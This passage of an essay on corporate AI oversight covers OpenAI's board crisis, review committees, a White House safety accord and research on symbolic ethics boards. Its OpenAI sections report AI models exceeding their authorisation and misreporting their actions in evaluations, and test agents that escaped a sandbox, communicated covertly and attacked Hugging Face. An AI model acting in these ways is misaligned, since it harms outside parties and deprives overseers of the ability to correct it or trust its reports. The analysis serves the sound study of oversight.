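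Some of the documents, such as OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, have also changed since then. Other ratings cover more than documents, such as the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, which has used 33 indicators across six areas of a company's safety practices. But no rating based on public information can establish what happened inside a company when somebody tried to stop a release. A few episodes at OpenAI provide some evidence of that.

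### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and investors pressed for his return. Four days later Altman was chief executive again, and most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him were leaving the board.

An independent review found that OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023 because of a breakdown in trust, not because of concerns about safety. The precise reasons remain in dispute, and people sometimes describe the removal as a failed attempt to stop dangerous AI. The board was not trying to block a release, so the episode does not show what would happen if a board did.

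Altman's dismissal and reinstatement at OpenAI show the limits of controlling a company through its chief executive, which is the main power that Anthropic's trust has. OpenAI's directors had the legal right to dismiss him, and no court overturned their decision. But the staff could leave, and the investors could withhold money. A board that cannot run the company without those people has to persuade them as well.

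Staff and investors lose much less when a release is halted than when a chief executive is removed. The staff keep their jobs, and the investors wait a few weeks for their revenue. That may be why OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee could delay two models without pushback. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee could delay a model that the company badly needed, or delay one for a year.

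### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). It had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations. One tested whether it stayed within what it was authorised to do, and the other whether it reported its actions accurately (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

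Exceeding instructions is worse when the model also hides it, because an overseer who could have corrected the model may not notice.

Scrapping Astra 6.1 was probably expensive for OpenAI. It announced the decision the day before its annual developer conference, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, argues against the suspicion that OpenAI called its own model too dangerous to gain publicity, because investors had been reacting badly to such concerns and OpenAI would have known this. On balance, the episode is good evidence that OpenAI will give up a release when its own tests go badly.

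The episode is much weaker evidence about the committee. Jain explained the decision in public, but the reports don't identify who made it. Perhaps the Safety Advisory Group recommended against release and Altman agreed, so the committee never had to use its power. Or perhaps the committee insisted on holding the model back. If managers made the decision themselves, it shows that they had good judgment in this case, but not that anyone could have stopped them from releasing the model.

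The quality of the tests matters too. GPT-6 Astra, the version OpenAI had already released, also had serious faults. On the day OpenAI confirmed the cancellation, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations, more often than earlier OpenAI models had. It sometimes created fake identities to deceive software developers. The model often seemed aware that it was in a simulation, but it also attacked targets it had described as real.

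Jackson thinks OpenAI made the right decision but should not have been the one to make it. Every developer has a financial incentive to have the best model on the market, and if one company holds back, its rivals can get ahead. Even honest, competent internal overseers could face the argument that a less careful rival will release something similar next month.

### The warnings before the Hugging Face incident

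OpenAI's most serious known failure of oversight did not involve a release. In July 2026, models that it was testing escaped from a sandbox, a restricted computing environment meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. About 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to work separately had found a way to communicate, and around 700 of them joined the attack. They stole internal credentials and copied private code. Not For Private Gain reconstructs the sequence from OpenAI's disclosures and news reports:

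| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| From 12 May | Agents exchange messages on an improvised message board. A team at OpenAI notices in May but does not understand what it means |
| 27 June | Staff connect suspicious activity to a test, but advise that stopping the test "was not required" |
| 4 July | The agents crash an internal server, and OpenAI repairs it |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests |
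| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses that someone has attacked it |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its own models were responsible |

Several employees therefore had a chance to stop the models before anyone outside was harmed, but they seem to have had no rule requiring them to do so. If OpenAI had halted every test in which agents acted outside their permissions, it would probably have stopped this one by the end of June. Instead, staff had to judge how serious each incident was, and the message board may have looked like a curiosity at the time. OpenAI also has software that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it was not running the software on these tests.

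The *New York Times* reported in September that, months before the attack, OpenAI had ignored employees' warnings about the security of its models. According to Duball's summary in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, company emails showed executives calling for faster testing, which then went ahead without appropriate security checks. The summary does not establish who received the warnings or whether anyone took them to the Safety and Security Committee.

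OpenAI has said that the committee is overseeing the investigation, but has not disclosed whether the committee had heard about the message board, the crashed server or earlier escapes. If it had not, its power to halt a release was no help, and if it had, its members made the same misjudgment as the staff.

The condition of the safety teams at the time is also unclear. Jain's predecessor as head of safety systems announced their departure days before the attack. The *Financial Times* reported that in July OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists.

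OpenAI responded by pausing some of its training and testing. It now monitors its models in most internal and external uses, including every internal use that involves tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). Constantin reported that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing the company needs. The extra computing gives managers a reason to reduce the monitoring once the incident is no longer in the news.

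### Models that stay inside the company

A developer can use a model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it at all. Apollo Research, a safety lab, warned about this more than a year before the Hugging Face attack. In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), Stix, Pistillo and colleagues define internal deployment as making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it. They expect the most advanced systems to be used internally first, because a company can gain more by using a powerful model to speed up its own research than by selling access to it.

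They are most concerned about two dangers. One is a model that secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend while the company uses it to build the next generation of models. The other is a company that gains great economic or political power from its private models before anyone outside notices. A rule that applies at release would come too late to prevent either.

Stix and colleagues propose that companies extend their frameworks to cover internal use. A company would test a model for hidden goals before its own staff used it, and decide in advance who may use it and for what. Two new bodies, an Internal Deployment Team and an Internal Deployment Overseeing Board, would supervise decisions about internal use and enforce the company's policies through technical monitoring and human review. The company would also tell selected staff and government agencies what the model can do, and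 plan with governments for emergencies.

Other industries offer precedents. People who work with dangerous pathogens, new chemicals or new pesticides face restrictions during research, well before they have anything to sell. Stix and colleagues also reviewed more than 20 passed or proposed AI laws in the United States and the European Union and found that "deploy" could cover internal use in most of them, so some regulators may not need a new law.

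In the Hugging Face case, the proposal would have given the employees who noticed the message board in May an obvious team to tell, and that team would have had the job of finding out what the agents were doing. But those models were still in training and testing, and a company could argue that it had not yet deployed them even internally. To prevent a similar attack, the two bodies would need authority over tests as well as use. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treated research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages, each with its own safeguards.

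The team would also need the power to stop a model without waiting for the board. Agents can do a lot of damage over a weekend, and a board can usually only review events afterwards and decide whether the model may restart. Because the proposal is addressed to the companies themselves, the chief executive could appoint both bodies and leave them understaffed. Their independence would depend on whether they could report to directors who had no part in the decision to use the model.

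### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, the day after OpenAI confirmed that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, leaders of six companies signed an agreement on oversight with President Trump. They came from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which is part of SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers that each company should establish:

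1. Controls that monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and use, and stop it from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor that assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that hears from the teams and the auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

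This is close to the three lines model that banks use, with an outside auditor added. It also covers training, which is when OpenAI's models escaped. If the companies follow it, directors will have sources of information other than the managers who want to release a model. OpenAI's committee seems to lack such sources.

The accord does not clearly give anyone the power to stop a release. The board committee must ensure that the company fixes the problems, but the company could release a model while still fixing them. OpenAI's memorandum with California does allow the committee to halt a release.

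The accord itself set no dates. On 3 December the White House published deadlines that it had agreed with the six companies, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
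| 31 December 2026 | Announce a timetable for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to convene a committee of independent directors, which would check whether the company is keeping its promises |

These deadlines are soon, but companies can easily meet them without changing much. A company has to hire an auditor by the end of December, but the auditor has no deadline for finishing any work. The board committee only has to "aim" to meet once. Boeing's safety committee met far more often, and a panel still blew off one of its planes. The companies also choose their own auditors, who may hesitate to offend a client.

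The accord has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves because their models are very complex and hard for outsiders to examine. However, the accord's third layer depends on outsiders examining those models.

Supporters see the accord as a beginning. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told reporters that it "isn't the only thing we will ever do", and the signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. According to the text, governments may eventually turn the measures into law. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the accord "in many ways a positive step" but said it leaves some questions unanswered.

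Critics doubt that companies will keep any voluntary promise when they face competition. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argues that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers can reduce the harm, because the public bears the consequences of unsafe decisions. The Hugging Face case partly supports this view. OpenAI already had a safety framework, an advisory group and a board committee, but testing still resumed three days after the agents crashed a server.

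The accord's supporters can reply that it calls for things OpenAI lacked or had not made public, such as an outside auditor who checks the controls on models in training. An auditor who asked in June whether the monitoring software was running on every test could have found the gap. The companies and the auditors still have to settle whether the auditors will get that kind of access.

Some members of Congress want the government to replace a developer's own board committee as the last body that can stop a release. By early December there were three serious bills on advanced AI, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to oversee the testing of advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the strictest on releases because it would require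 a developer to get the government's approval before each one.

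## Why oversight bodies lose force inside companies

A committee can keep its charter and its right to stop a product after managers have stopped paying attention to it. Frimpong (2026), in *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, uses the term "ethics suppression" for oversight that exists on paper but has little effect on decisions. It differs from ethics washing, in which a company sets up a committee mainly to look responsible. In ethics suppression, managers may have meant what the charter said and started to work around the committee only when a rival announced an earlier launch date. Frimpong compared Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft using company documents, public statements and reports of governance disputes, which is enough evidence to describe the pattern but not to estimate how common it is.

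An oversight body can lose force in at least four ways, and several can happen at once. The table shows what each might look like for a lender's oversight committee.

| How the committee loses force | Example at the lender |
|---|---|
| Management controls its members and budget | The chief executive moves the committee's only statistician to the marketing team |
| It sees only what it is shown | The head of lending's staff write every paper and leave out the tests that went badly |
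| Its members are rewarded for speed or agreement | Half the members earn a bonus if the new model launches by June |
| Its procedures become ends in themselves | The committee checks that every form is complete and never asks whether the model is fair |

### Management controls the members and the budget

A chief executive can weaken an inconvenient oversight committee by leaving a seat vacant or taking away its analyst. This has much the same effect as abolishing the committee and attracts less attention.

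Companies can also do this by accident. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former ethics staff at technology companies, and spent about 40 hours observing industry talks and webinars. Ethics staff depended on personal relationships with engineers and managers, and frequent reorganisations kept breaking these. One intern had three bosses in three months. The researchers also contacted ten product managers at large technology companies. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible-AI team at their own company. ("Responsible AI" is the usual company name for work on fairness, safety and transparency.)

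Lack of money is an even more common complaint. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies published up to August 2025. More than 120 reported that companies often gave responsible AI work a lower priority than other AI development. Staff described small teams, insecure jobs, and deadlines and budgets set by the product teams whose work they were checking. Most of the studies relied on interviews, and staff in nearly any department will say they need more money. Only two studies included controlled experiments, so the review is much better evidence of what responsible AI staff experience than of how much harm they prevent.

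Oversight staff also find it hard to defend their budget because their successes are invisible. A programmer can show a finished product, but nobody sees the scandal that was avoided when oversight staff stop a harmful launch. For *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2024), Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort interviewed 17 people who worked with AI or data science in companies, governments, universities and nonprofits. One interviewee said that responsible-AI staff were often among the first to be fired because they seemed to do badly on measures designed for people who write code.

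### The body sees only what it is shown

A committee cannot object to a product that nobody brings to it. Ali and colleagues interviewed a director at a large technology company who had never consulted its fairness team, although almost everything the director oversaw involved automation. The director said that ethical problems rarely surfaced because the company was well managed, but academics had publicly criticised the director's part of the company several times for racial bias in its algorithms.

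Eight of Hadley and colleagues' interviewees worked with an algorithm review board, a committee that examines algorithms before or during their use. One of these boards reviewed an algorithm only if its developers asked, and two others reviewed only documentation. Developers have little reason to ask for a review they expect to find problems, and a board that reads only documentation sees only what the writer chose to include.

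Reviewers also miss alternatives when they are brought in late. Ethics staff told Ali and colleagues that product teams often consulted them after training a model and shortly before launching it. By then, reviewers face a deadline and see only the finished product, not the other data the team could have used or the simpler system that would have done the job without AI. Staff who joined at the design stage reported better results.

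In larger companies the information may never reach the right department. McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues (2025), in *Trust and Transparency in AI*, interviewed 15 professionals in Ireland and the UK whose organisations used AI in their main business. Ten described poor communication between departments, and ten said they had to take other companies' compliance on blind faith. The researchers recruited participants through their own professional networks, so these counts don't measure how widespread the worries are.

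### Members are rewarded for speed or agreement

*Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2020) draws on 2019 interviews with 26 people who worked on responsible AI at 19 organisations. Eleven did this work as volunteers, on top of their official jobs. Some volunteers investigated possible bias in models close to release, and in several cases this persuaded the company to create a full-time team. But volunteers struggled to get credit for this work in performance reviews, and interviewees most commonly said their employer measured them on work that brought in revenue. Most organisations acted only under outside pressure, such as bad press.

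An employee who delays a launch can therefore damage their career to benefit people who will never know. Ali and colleagues found that ethics staff carried much of this risk personally, especially those from marginalised backgrounds. Several interviewees mentioned Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist who co-led Google's ethical AI team and left in 2020 after a dispute over a research paper. Google said it had accepted her resignation, and Gebru said she had been fired. Another interviewee had started the AI ethics work at a previous employer but left after realising that anyone who found a serious problem just before a launch would have to act as a whistleblower without protection.

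Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews, and many declined because of confidentiality agreements or worries about privacy. The sample may therefore leave out the most frightened employees or include too many who left with a grievance.

The pressure to agree is usually gentler than a threat of dismissal. Ethics staff needed engineers to explain models and run tests, so they had to avoid annoying them. One described having to "ping" engineers for help, but not too often. Another avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and offered to help teams make a better product. This is a sensible way to get teams to listen, and it works well when the fair product is also the better one. But it gives the reviewer little basis for objecting when the product is profitable and harms someone who isn't a customer.

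Companies also tend to put the burden of proof on whoever objects. An intern at a company that profited from user engagement had to look for evidence that the company would lose more by leaving a feature alone than by limiting it. The intern never saw anyone produce evidence that strong. A manager who wanted to launch the feature did not have to prove it was harmless.

### Procedures become ends in themselves

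Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, studied a technology organisation that was trying hard to oversee its AI systems well. They observed about 22 hours of meetings and working sessions in 2023 and interviewed five employees. The governance team wrote templates, trained data scientists and coached them through the forms. Most of the data scientists ignored the templates. One skipped the sections on fairness and validation, and one team filled in its forms after the fact, solely to show clients that it had complied. When the researchers asked another data scientist what ethical concerns a project might raise, the data scientist immediately said there were none.

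In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan offered an explanation for why organisations keep procedures that their staff ignore. Organisations adopt certain structures because regulators, customers and the public expect them. Having them helps a company win trust and money, whether or not they improve its work. Following them to the letter might disrupt that work, so the organisation can keep the structures separate from what staff do each day, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling. For example, a school principal can introduce a policy to improve teaching but is not usually in the classroom to see whether teachers follow it. Decoupling gives managers a reason not to inspect too closely, since an inspection might reveal that staff are not following the procedures.

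Later researchers distinguished two kinds of gap. The first occurs when staff do not follow a policy, as at Nahar and colleagues' organisation. The second can occur even when staff follow the policy exactly. For example, a lender could complete a fairness assessment for every model, as its policy requires, and still have unfair models because the assessment measures the wrong thing. Ali and colleagues expect this second gap to be common in AI ethics, where results are hard to measure. It is also harder to detect, because an inspector who checks whether staff follow the policy will find that they do.

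Laws can encourage gaps between formal oversight and practice. In *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992), the sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how 346 American organisations responded to civil rights law, which banned discrimination but was vague about how employers should comply. Many created equal-opportunity offices and written rules as visible signs of effort, a response known as symbolic compliance. In later work, Edelman and colleagues found that federal judges increasingly treated the existence of such structures as evidence of fair treatment without asking whether they worked, so employers had in effect helped to define what the law required of them.

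The EU's AI Act leaves similar room for interpretation, since it does not say how much authority an overseer needs. *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis* (2026) proposes that as regulatory pressure grows, companies will add visible AI committees and reports faster than they add real control. Nobody can test this prediction properly until the Act's main duties apply. Edelman also saw a more hopeful possibility, that the staff of an office created for show may come to believe in its purpose and push the company to take it seriously.

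The accounting scholar Michael Power explained in *The Audit Society* (1997) how auditing can become a ritual. Auditors cannot check everything a large organisation does, so they check its system of controls. The organisation then produces records that are easy to audit, and people are reassured by the result. Power thought this could go wrong in two opposite ways: staff may keep the audit separate from their real work, as in decoupling, or they may reorganise their work around what the auditor measures. Suppose the lender's auditors start counting overrides with no written reason. Within a year every override may have one, but the auditors still won't know whether the overrides were justified.

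The people who build AI systems seem particularly likely to treat checks by others as paperwork. For *Engaged AI Governance*, Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos (2026) held a workshop on 14 requirements drawn from the AI Act at a start-up with about ten people in development and related roles. Participants took requirements seriously if they helped users or the developers themselves, but saw those meant for verification as box-ticking, even though an oversight committee depends on the records they produce. The study covered one small company whose products were not high-risk. Jarvers was also the company's AI governance officer, so the developers may have been politer about the rules than they would have been with a stranger.

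Staff can become more engaged. In an experiment by Nahar and colleagues with 29 practitioners, those who read surprising, specific stories about how their own system could hurt someone spent about ten times as long looking for possible harms as those who read more ordinary stories. Nobody knows whether the effect would last after staff had filled in many forms.

### Telling symbolic oversight from working oversight

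A symbolic committee can have the same charter, members and minutes as a working one. The most useful test is whether anything changes when the committee disagrees with a powerful manager. For example, if the committee objects to a model that the head of lending wants to launch, the company might change the model or the launch date. A committee is symbolic if its objections never lead to such changes, even when it argues well.

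The approval rate is a poor substitute for this test. Suppose the lender's committee approved all 40 proposals it received last year. It may have approved them without reading them, or developers may have tested every model on young borrowers before submitting it because they knew the committee would otherwise refuse it. An auditor could tell which happened by comparing early drafts with the final proposals and asking developers why they made each change. The auditor could also submit a proposal with a serious planted flaw, such as an input that closely tracks race, and see whether the committee notices it.

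It also helps to follow up on the committee's conditions. If it approved a model on condition that the developers fix the income estimates for self-employed people, someone should check before the launch that they did. Ali and colleagues cite a survey in which 80% of people who audit algorithms said they had made recommendations that were not implemented. This does not mean that companies ignore most advice, because the 80% includes auditors who had only one recommendation ignored. The lender should count how many of its own committee's recommendations were not implemented.

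It also matters when a team completes its forms. One team in Nahar and colleagues' study completed them afterwards, and they would have looked fine to anybody who did not check the dates.

A symbolic committee, like the human review that Green criticised, can be worse than none because it creates what Gaube and colleagues call an illusion of control.

### Google's external council

In June 2018, after employees protested against a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, Google published a set of AI principles. On 26 March 2019, it announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council to advise on difficult issues such as facial recognition. The council had eight members, including academics, a former diplomat and the head of a drone company. It was supposed to meet four times that year.

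On 30 March, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti announced that he would not serve on the council. On 1 April, Google employees published a petition to remove Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, because of her views on transgender people and immigration. More than 2,000 employees signed it. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, after nine days and before it had ever met, telling the news site Vox that the council could not work as intended.

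Google's council is a clear case of management controlling the members. Google chose all eight and could end the council with a short statement. The council had not yet had a chance to criticise anything, so Google did not end it to silence criticism. But if management could dissolve the council over a dispute about its membership, the council could hardly have survived one about an important product.

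The council would probably have struggled to get information too. Vox's Kelsey Piper pointed out that four meetings were not enough for unpaid members to understand everything Google was doing with AI. The council never gave any advice. The employees who signed the petition changed the company's plans in four days, although they had no formal role in overseeing AI.

### Axon's ethics board

Axon, which makes Taser stun guns and police body cameras, set up an AI ethics board of outside experts in 2018. The board could only advise, but for several years the company listened. In 2019 the board recommended against facial recognition on body cameras, partly because the technology was less accurate for some groups of people, and Axon agreed not to sell it. The armed drone ended this good relationship:

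| Date in 2022 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Spring | Axon consults the board about a small trial in which police would use a drone armed with a Taser. The board votes 8–4 against it |
| 24 May | A gunman kills 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas |
| 2 June | Axon announces that it is developing Taser drones to stop school shootings. The board publicly objects |
| 5 June | Axon says it is pausing the project |
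| 6 June | Nine of the board's 12 members announce their resignation |

The main problem for Axon's oversight board was that it had seen only part of the plan. It had spent its time on a narrow trial in which a drone might replace a police officer's gun. The drones Axon announced would have worked inside schools, alongside constant surveillance. The nine members who resigned said in their statement that they had not expected the announcement and had pleaded with the company to pull back when they learned of it. Because Axon's leaders decided what to put before the board and when, they could announce a much bigger idea before the board had examined it.

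Little suggests that the members were rewarded for agreement, since most of them voted against a project that the chief executive, Rick Smith, cared about. The board had not become a formality either. Smith said that the school drone was only an idea, far from being a product, and that the company had moved quickly because it wanted to stop mass shootings. That may be true, but an advisory board can most easily improve an idea at an early stage.

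The board achieved much more than Google's council. It kept facial recognition off the body cameras of a leading supplier for years, and its public objection probably contributed to the pause, although many others also criticised the drone. By resigning, the members penalised Axon for ignoring them, but they could do this only once. The company's promise lasted about six years, until December 2025, when police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras that could recognise faces.

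### Review bodies that changed or blocked products

Some oversight bodies do stop products. In *Money, mimicry and mind control* (2021), the Reuters journalists Paresh Dave and Jeffrey Dastin described a proposal for Google's cloud business to help a financial firm decide whom to lend to. A committee of about 20 managers, social scientists and engineers considered it in October 2020, 18 months after Google had dissolved its external council. The committee voted unanimously against the deal because members worried that a system trained on past lending would repeat past discrimination. It also decided to turn down all work on creditworthiness until it could resolve such concerns.

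Dave and Dastin also reported that Google had blocked new features for reading emotions. An IBM board rejected a client's request for an advanced facial recognition system, and a Microsoft panel restricted software that imitates voices. The information came from the companies' own ethics chiefs, who naturally preferred to talk about their successes. Still, these bodies turned down revenue, which a purely symbolic committee would not do.

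The bodies were all inside the company, included people with the authority to enforce a decision, and reviewed a specific product or deal instead of offering general advice. At Google Cloud, the committee considered the lending deal before anyone had promised it to the client, so nobody had to break a contract.

Hadley and colleagues found similar features in their interviews. Five of the eight review boards could decide whether an algorithm went ahead, and all five were in health care or finance, where staff are used to regulators and to asking for approval. The boards in government and technology, and one of the four in health care, could only advise. Asked what makes internal governance of AI succeed, ten of the 17 interviewees mentioned fitting it into existing governance, such as a bank's checks on its models. A new model at such a bank goes through the board automatically, so nobody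 has to persuade a busy product manager to attend an ethics review. Six interviewees mentioned support from senior leaders.

The interviewees offered opinions about what works rather than measurements. The organisations with boards counted reviews, approvals and overdue findings, but none could say what number would indicate success. One finance interviewee treated the lack of public failures as a sign of success, but a company could also avoid them by luck. Thirteen of the 17 named the tension between responsible AI and profit as a challenge, and seven said that people saw governance as losing money because it slowed development.

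Better evidence comes from the older field of equal opportunity, whose offices were Edelman's classic example of symbolic structures. *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (2006), by the sociologists Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly, followed 708 American workplaces between 1971 and 2002 to see whether equal-opportunity measures changed who became a manager. Diversity training had little effect. Making particular people responsible for the results, for example through a dedicated committee or member of staff, led to the broadest gains for women and Black employees. Companies that did this may have been more committed in other ways, but the study suggests that a committee with a clear job need not be merely symbolic. No one has yet done an equivalent study of AI oversight bodies.

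Companies are also giving more people responsible-AI jobs. Deng and colleagues report that before 2023, this work usually depended on individual enthusiasts. Since then, studies have found more specialised roles, regular fairness tests and oversight boards that draw on several departments. Some companies now judge staff partly on the quality of their documentation, which gives those employees a direct incentive to be careful. Staff also get funding more easily when they can cite a law, so the regulation that encourages symbolic committees can also help working ones.

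### The case for staying close to management

Management can weaken a committee in many ways, but appointing outsiders does not necessarily make it more effective. Google's outside council had no influence on any product, while its internal committee blocked a whole category of business. Insiders know which projects are under way and whom to ask about them. They can also act before a release, when a design is easier to change. Rakova and colleagues make this case for internal reviews, but add that outside critics can pressure a company more freely because they don't risk their jobs.

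Closeness also gives insiders influence that does not appear in a charter. Some ethics staff in Ali and colleagues' study found out who had the most influence on a product team and made sure that person was in the room, which an outside adviser who visits four times a year cannot do. But results then depend on personalities, so two equally risky products may be treated very differently because one team's manager is friendly.

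Insiders are probably more effective when a product needs improving than when the company should abandon it. Several people told Ali and colleagues about a case in which the right answer was not to use AI for the feature. Rakova and colleagues held a workshop in which 13 groups discussed how an AI company should be organised. Several said the company should ask whether it needs a system before asking how to make it fair, and wanted people at many levels to have a veto that no one could overrule.

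If so many people each had an absolute veto, the lender would struggle to launch anything, and some of the vetoes would be mistaken. The lender already has a narrower safeguard, the chief risk officer's veto. The committee's specialists could therefore work alongside the developers from the start, as long as the chief risk officer stayed out of the design, because someone who has spent six months improving a model is badly placed to recommend scrapping it.

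## How overseers can be held to account

A chief risk officer who had no part in designing a model can still misuse the power to veto it, either by blocking anything that might cause trouble or by letting the chief executive's favourite projects through. Somebody therefore has to oversee the chief risk officer, but the same argument applies to that overseer, so the chain of overseers would never end.

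### Where the checking stops

Most companies arrange their overseers in a chain that ends with the shareholders. A chain works only if the people at the top are honest and well informed, or at least suffer from their own mistakes. Shareholders lose money when a lending model approves bad loans, but they know very little about the model and lose little when it wrongly refuses people.

Cost also limits how many layers of review a company should add. Suppose the model makes 100 errors and each layer of reviewers catches 60% of the errors that reach it. Four layers would catch 60, 24, about 10 and about 4 errors. At some point another layer costs more than it saves, and the company should accept the remaining errors as part of what Jensen and Meckling called residual loss. But these figures assume that the reviewers in each layer examine the evidence themselves. If all four layers rely on the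 same summary from the head of lending's staff, none of them will catch an error that the summary omits.

In *Institutionalizing Distrust, Enculturating Trust* (1998), the criminologist John Braithwaite suggested arranging the guardians in a circle instead, so that they check one another. At the lender, internal auditors could examine the risk department, the board could question the auditors, a regulator could examine the board, and employees anywhere could report what they saw to the regulator. If one body were dishonest, the others could still do their work.

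A circle of overseers who check one another works only if its members have different interests and their own sources of information, and don't trade favours. A chief auditor who hopes to become the next chief risk officer may go easy on the risk department. A circle is also bad at making decisions, because two bodies that disagree about a model can block each other indefinitely. A lender could therefore use a chain of command for decisions and a circle for information. The head of lending decides and the board can overrule, but auditors, risk staff and employees can report a problem without the head of lending's permission.

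### Laux's six principles

Laux offers a more detailed design, based on the sociologist Piotr Sztompka's argument that democracies earn trust by building distrust into their institutions. Elections and courts, for example, protect people who trusted the wrong leader. Laux condenses Sztompka's twelve democratic principles into six for the people who oversee AI.

Justification means giving reasons for an overseer's role and supporting them with the kind of evidence that Green wants before anyone relies on human review. Laux warns that such evidence can create an illusion of certainty when people disagree about the goal. The lender can measure how many forged payslips its underwriters catch, but it must decide what "fair" means before it can measure whether they make lending fair.

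Periodical mandates are fixed terms of office. Laux intends them mainly for outside auditors, who have a reason to please the client if they want to be hired again. The lender could change its audit firm every five years and give the specialists on its oversight committee three-year terms.

Rotation may force out an auditor who has just learned how the model works. Laux suggests combining some rotation with a minimum level of competence. If the terms of three specialists end in different years, two of them will always have at least a year's experience. Rotating competent auditors is harder at the companies that build the most capable models, because few people can evaluate those models and many of those people have worked together.

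Collective decisions make it harder for one corrupt or careless person to do damage. The EU's AI Act requires two people to confirm certain biometric matches, but Laux points out that two are almost always too few to improve the group's judgment. Suppose each reviewer is independently right 80% of the time. Two reviewers will disagree in 32% of cases, and somebody will have to break the tie. A majority of three will be right about 90% of the time. But on hard cases that each reviewer gets right only 40% of the time, a majority of three will be right about 35% of the time. Voting is better suited to deciding a disputed loan than to deciding whether to launch a model, because one executive should be accountable for the launch.

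Laux uses "limited competence" to mean limited authority. Overseers who understand a system best tend to gain power, because everyone else defers to them. To counter this, Laux proposes having several bodies with similar technical skill. At the lender, the team that tests the model for bias should not also investigate complaints about its tests, and internal audit should have its own statistician who can dispute the results.

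Justiciability and accountability mean that people can challenge a decision and that overseers can face consequences. The lender could let rejected applicants appeal to someone outside the lending department who can reverse the decision. Laux also raises the possibility of holding overseers liable for negligence, as doctors already are.

Transparency, the last principle, applies to the oversight as well as the model. The lender should disclose whether a person reads the file, whether that person relies on another AI system, and how well its reviewers did in tests. An applicant would learn much more from "a person checks one rejection in twenty" than from "we keep a human in the loop".

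Laux expects each principle to improve incentives wherever it applies, but is less sure about competence, which fixed terms may reduce. Laux did not test these predictions. Laux designed the principles mainly for public institutions and says only that they may be relevant to companies. A company can adopt justification and appeals fairly easily. Transparency is harder because a company has trade secrets, and its customers cannot vote out the board. Managers could adopt all six principles and still appoint friends to every position, so the company also needs to measure how well its overseers perform.

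### Measuring an overseer

Internal auditors can plant known errors in a reviewer's queue and count how many the reviewer catches. If the reviewer finds 30 out of 50, the catch rate is about 60%, though with so few errors the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 74%. Software testers use the same method to estimate how many genuine errors remain:

*genuine errors ≈ genuine errors found / share of planted errors found*

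A reviewer who catches 60% of planted errors and has corrected 90 genuine ones has probably missed about 60 more. This estimate assumes that the planted errors are as hard to spot as the genuine ones, so auditors should plant real mistakes that were discovered later. They should also plant correct decisions that look suspicious, because a reviewer who rejects everything will catch every planted error. Reviewers can still cheat by warning each other that a test is under way.

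Records of overrides and their outcomes show how good a reviewer's own judgment is. In lending, however, underwriters can protect their records by refusing loans that the model approved, because a rejected applicant can't default. The lender could grant a small random share of these loans anyway, up to a modest amount. It would lose some money on bad loans, but it would learn how often underwriters refuse applicants who would have repaid.

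The time a reviewer spends on each case is easy to measure, but it reveals only the worst reviewing. Someone who closes a file in 40 seconds when it takes fifteen minutes to read has not read it, so a very short time is a good reason to check the reviewer's work. A long time is not evidence of care, because the reviewer may have left the file open while doing something else, and reviewers who know that their manager ranks them by time can do this deliberately.

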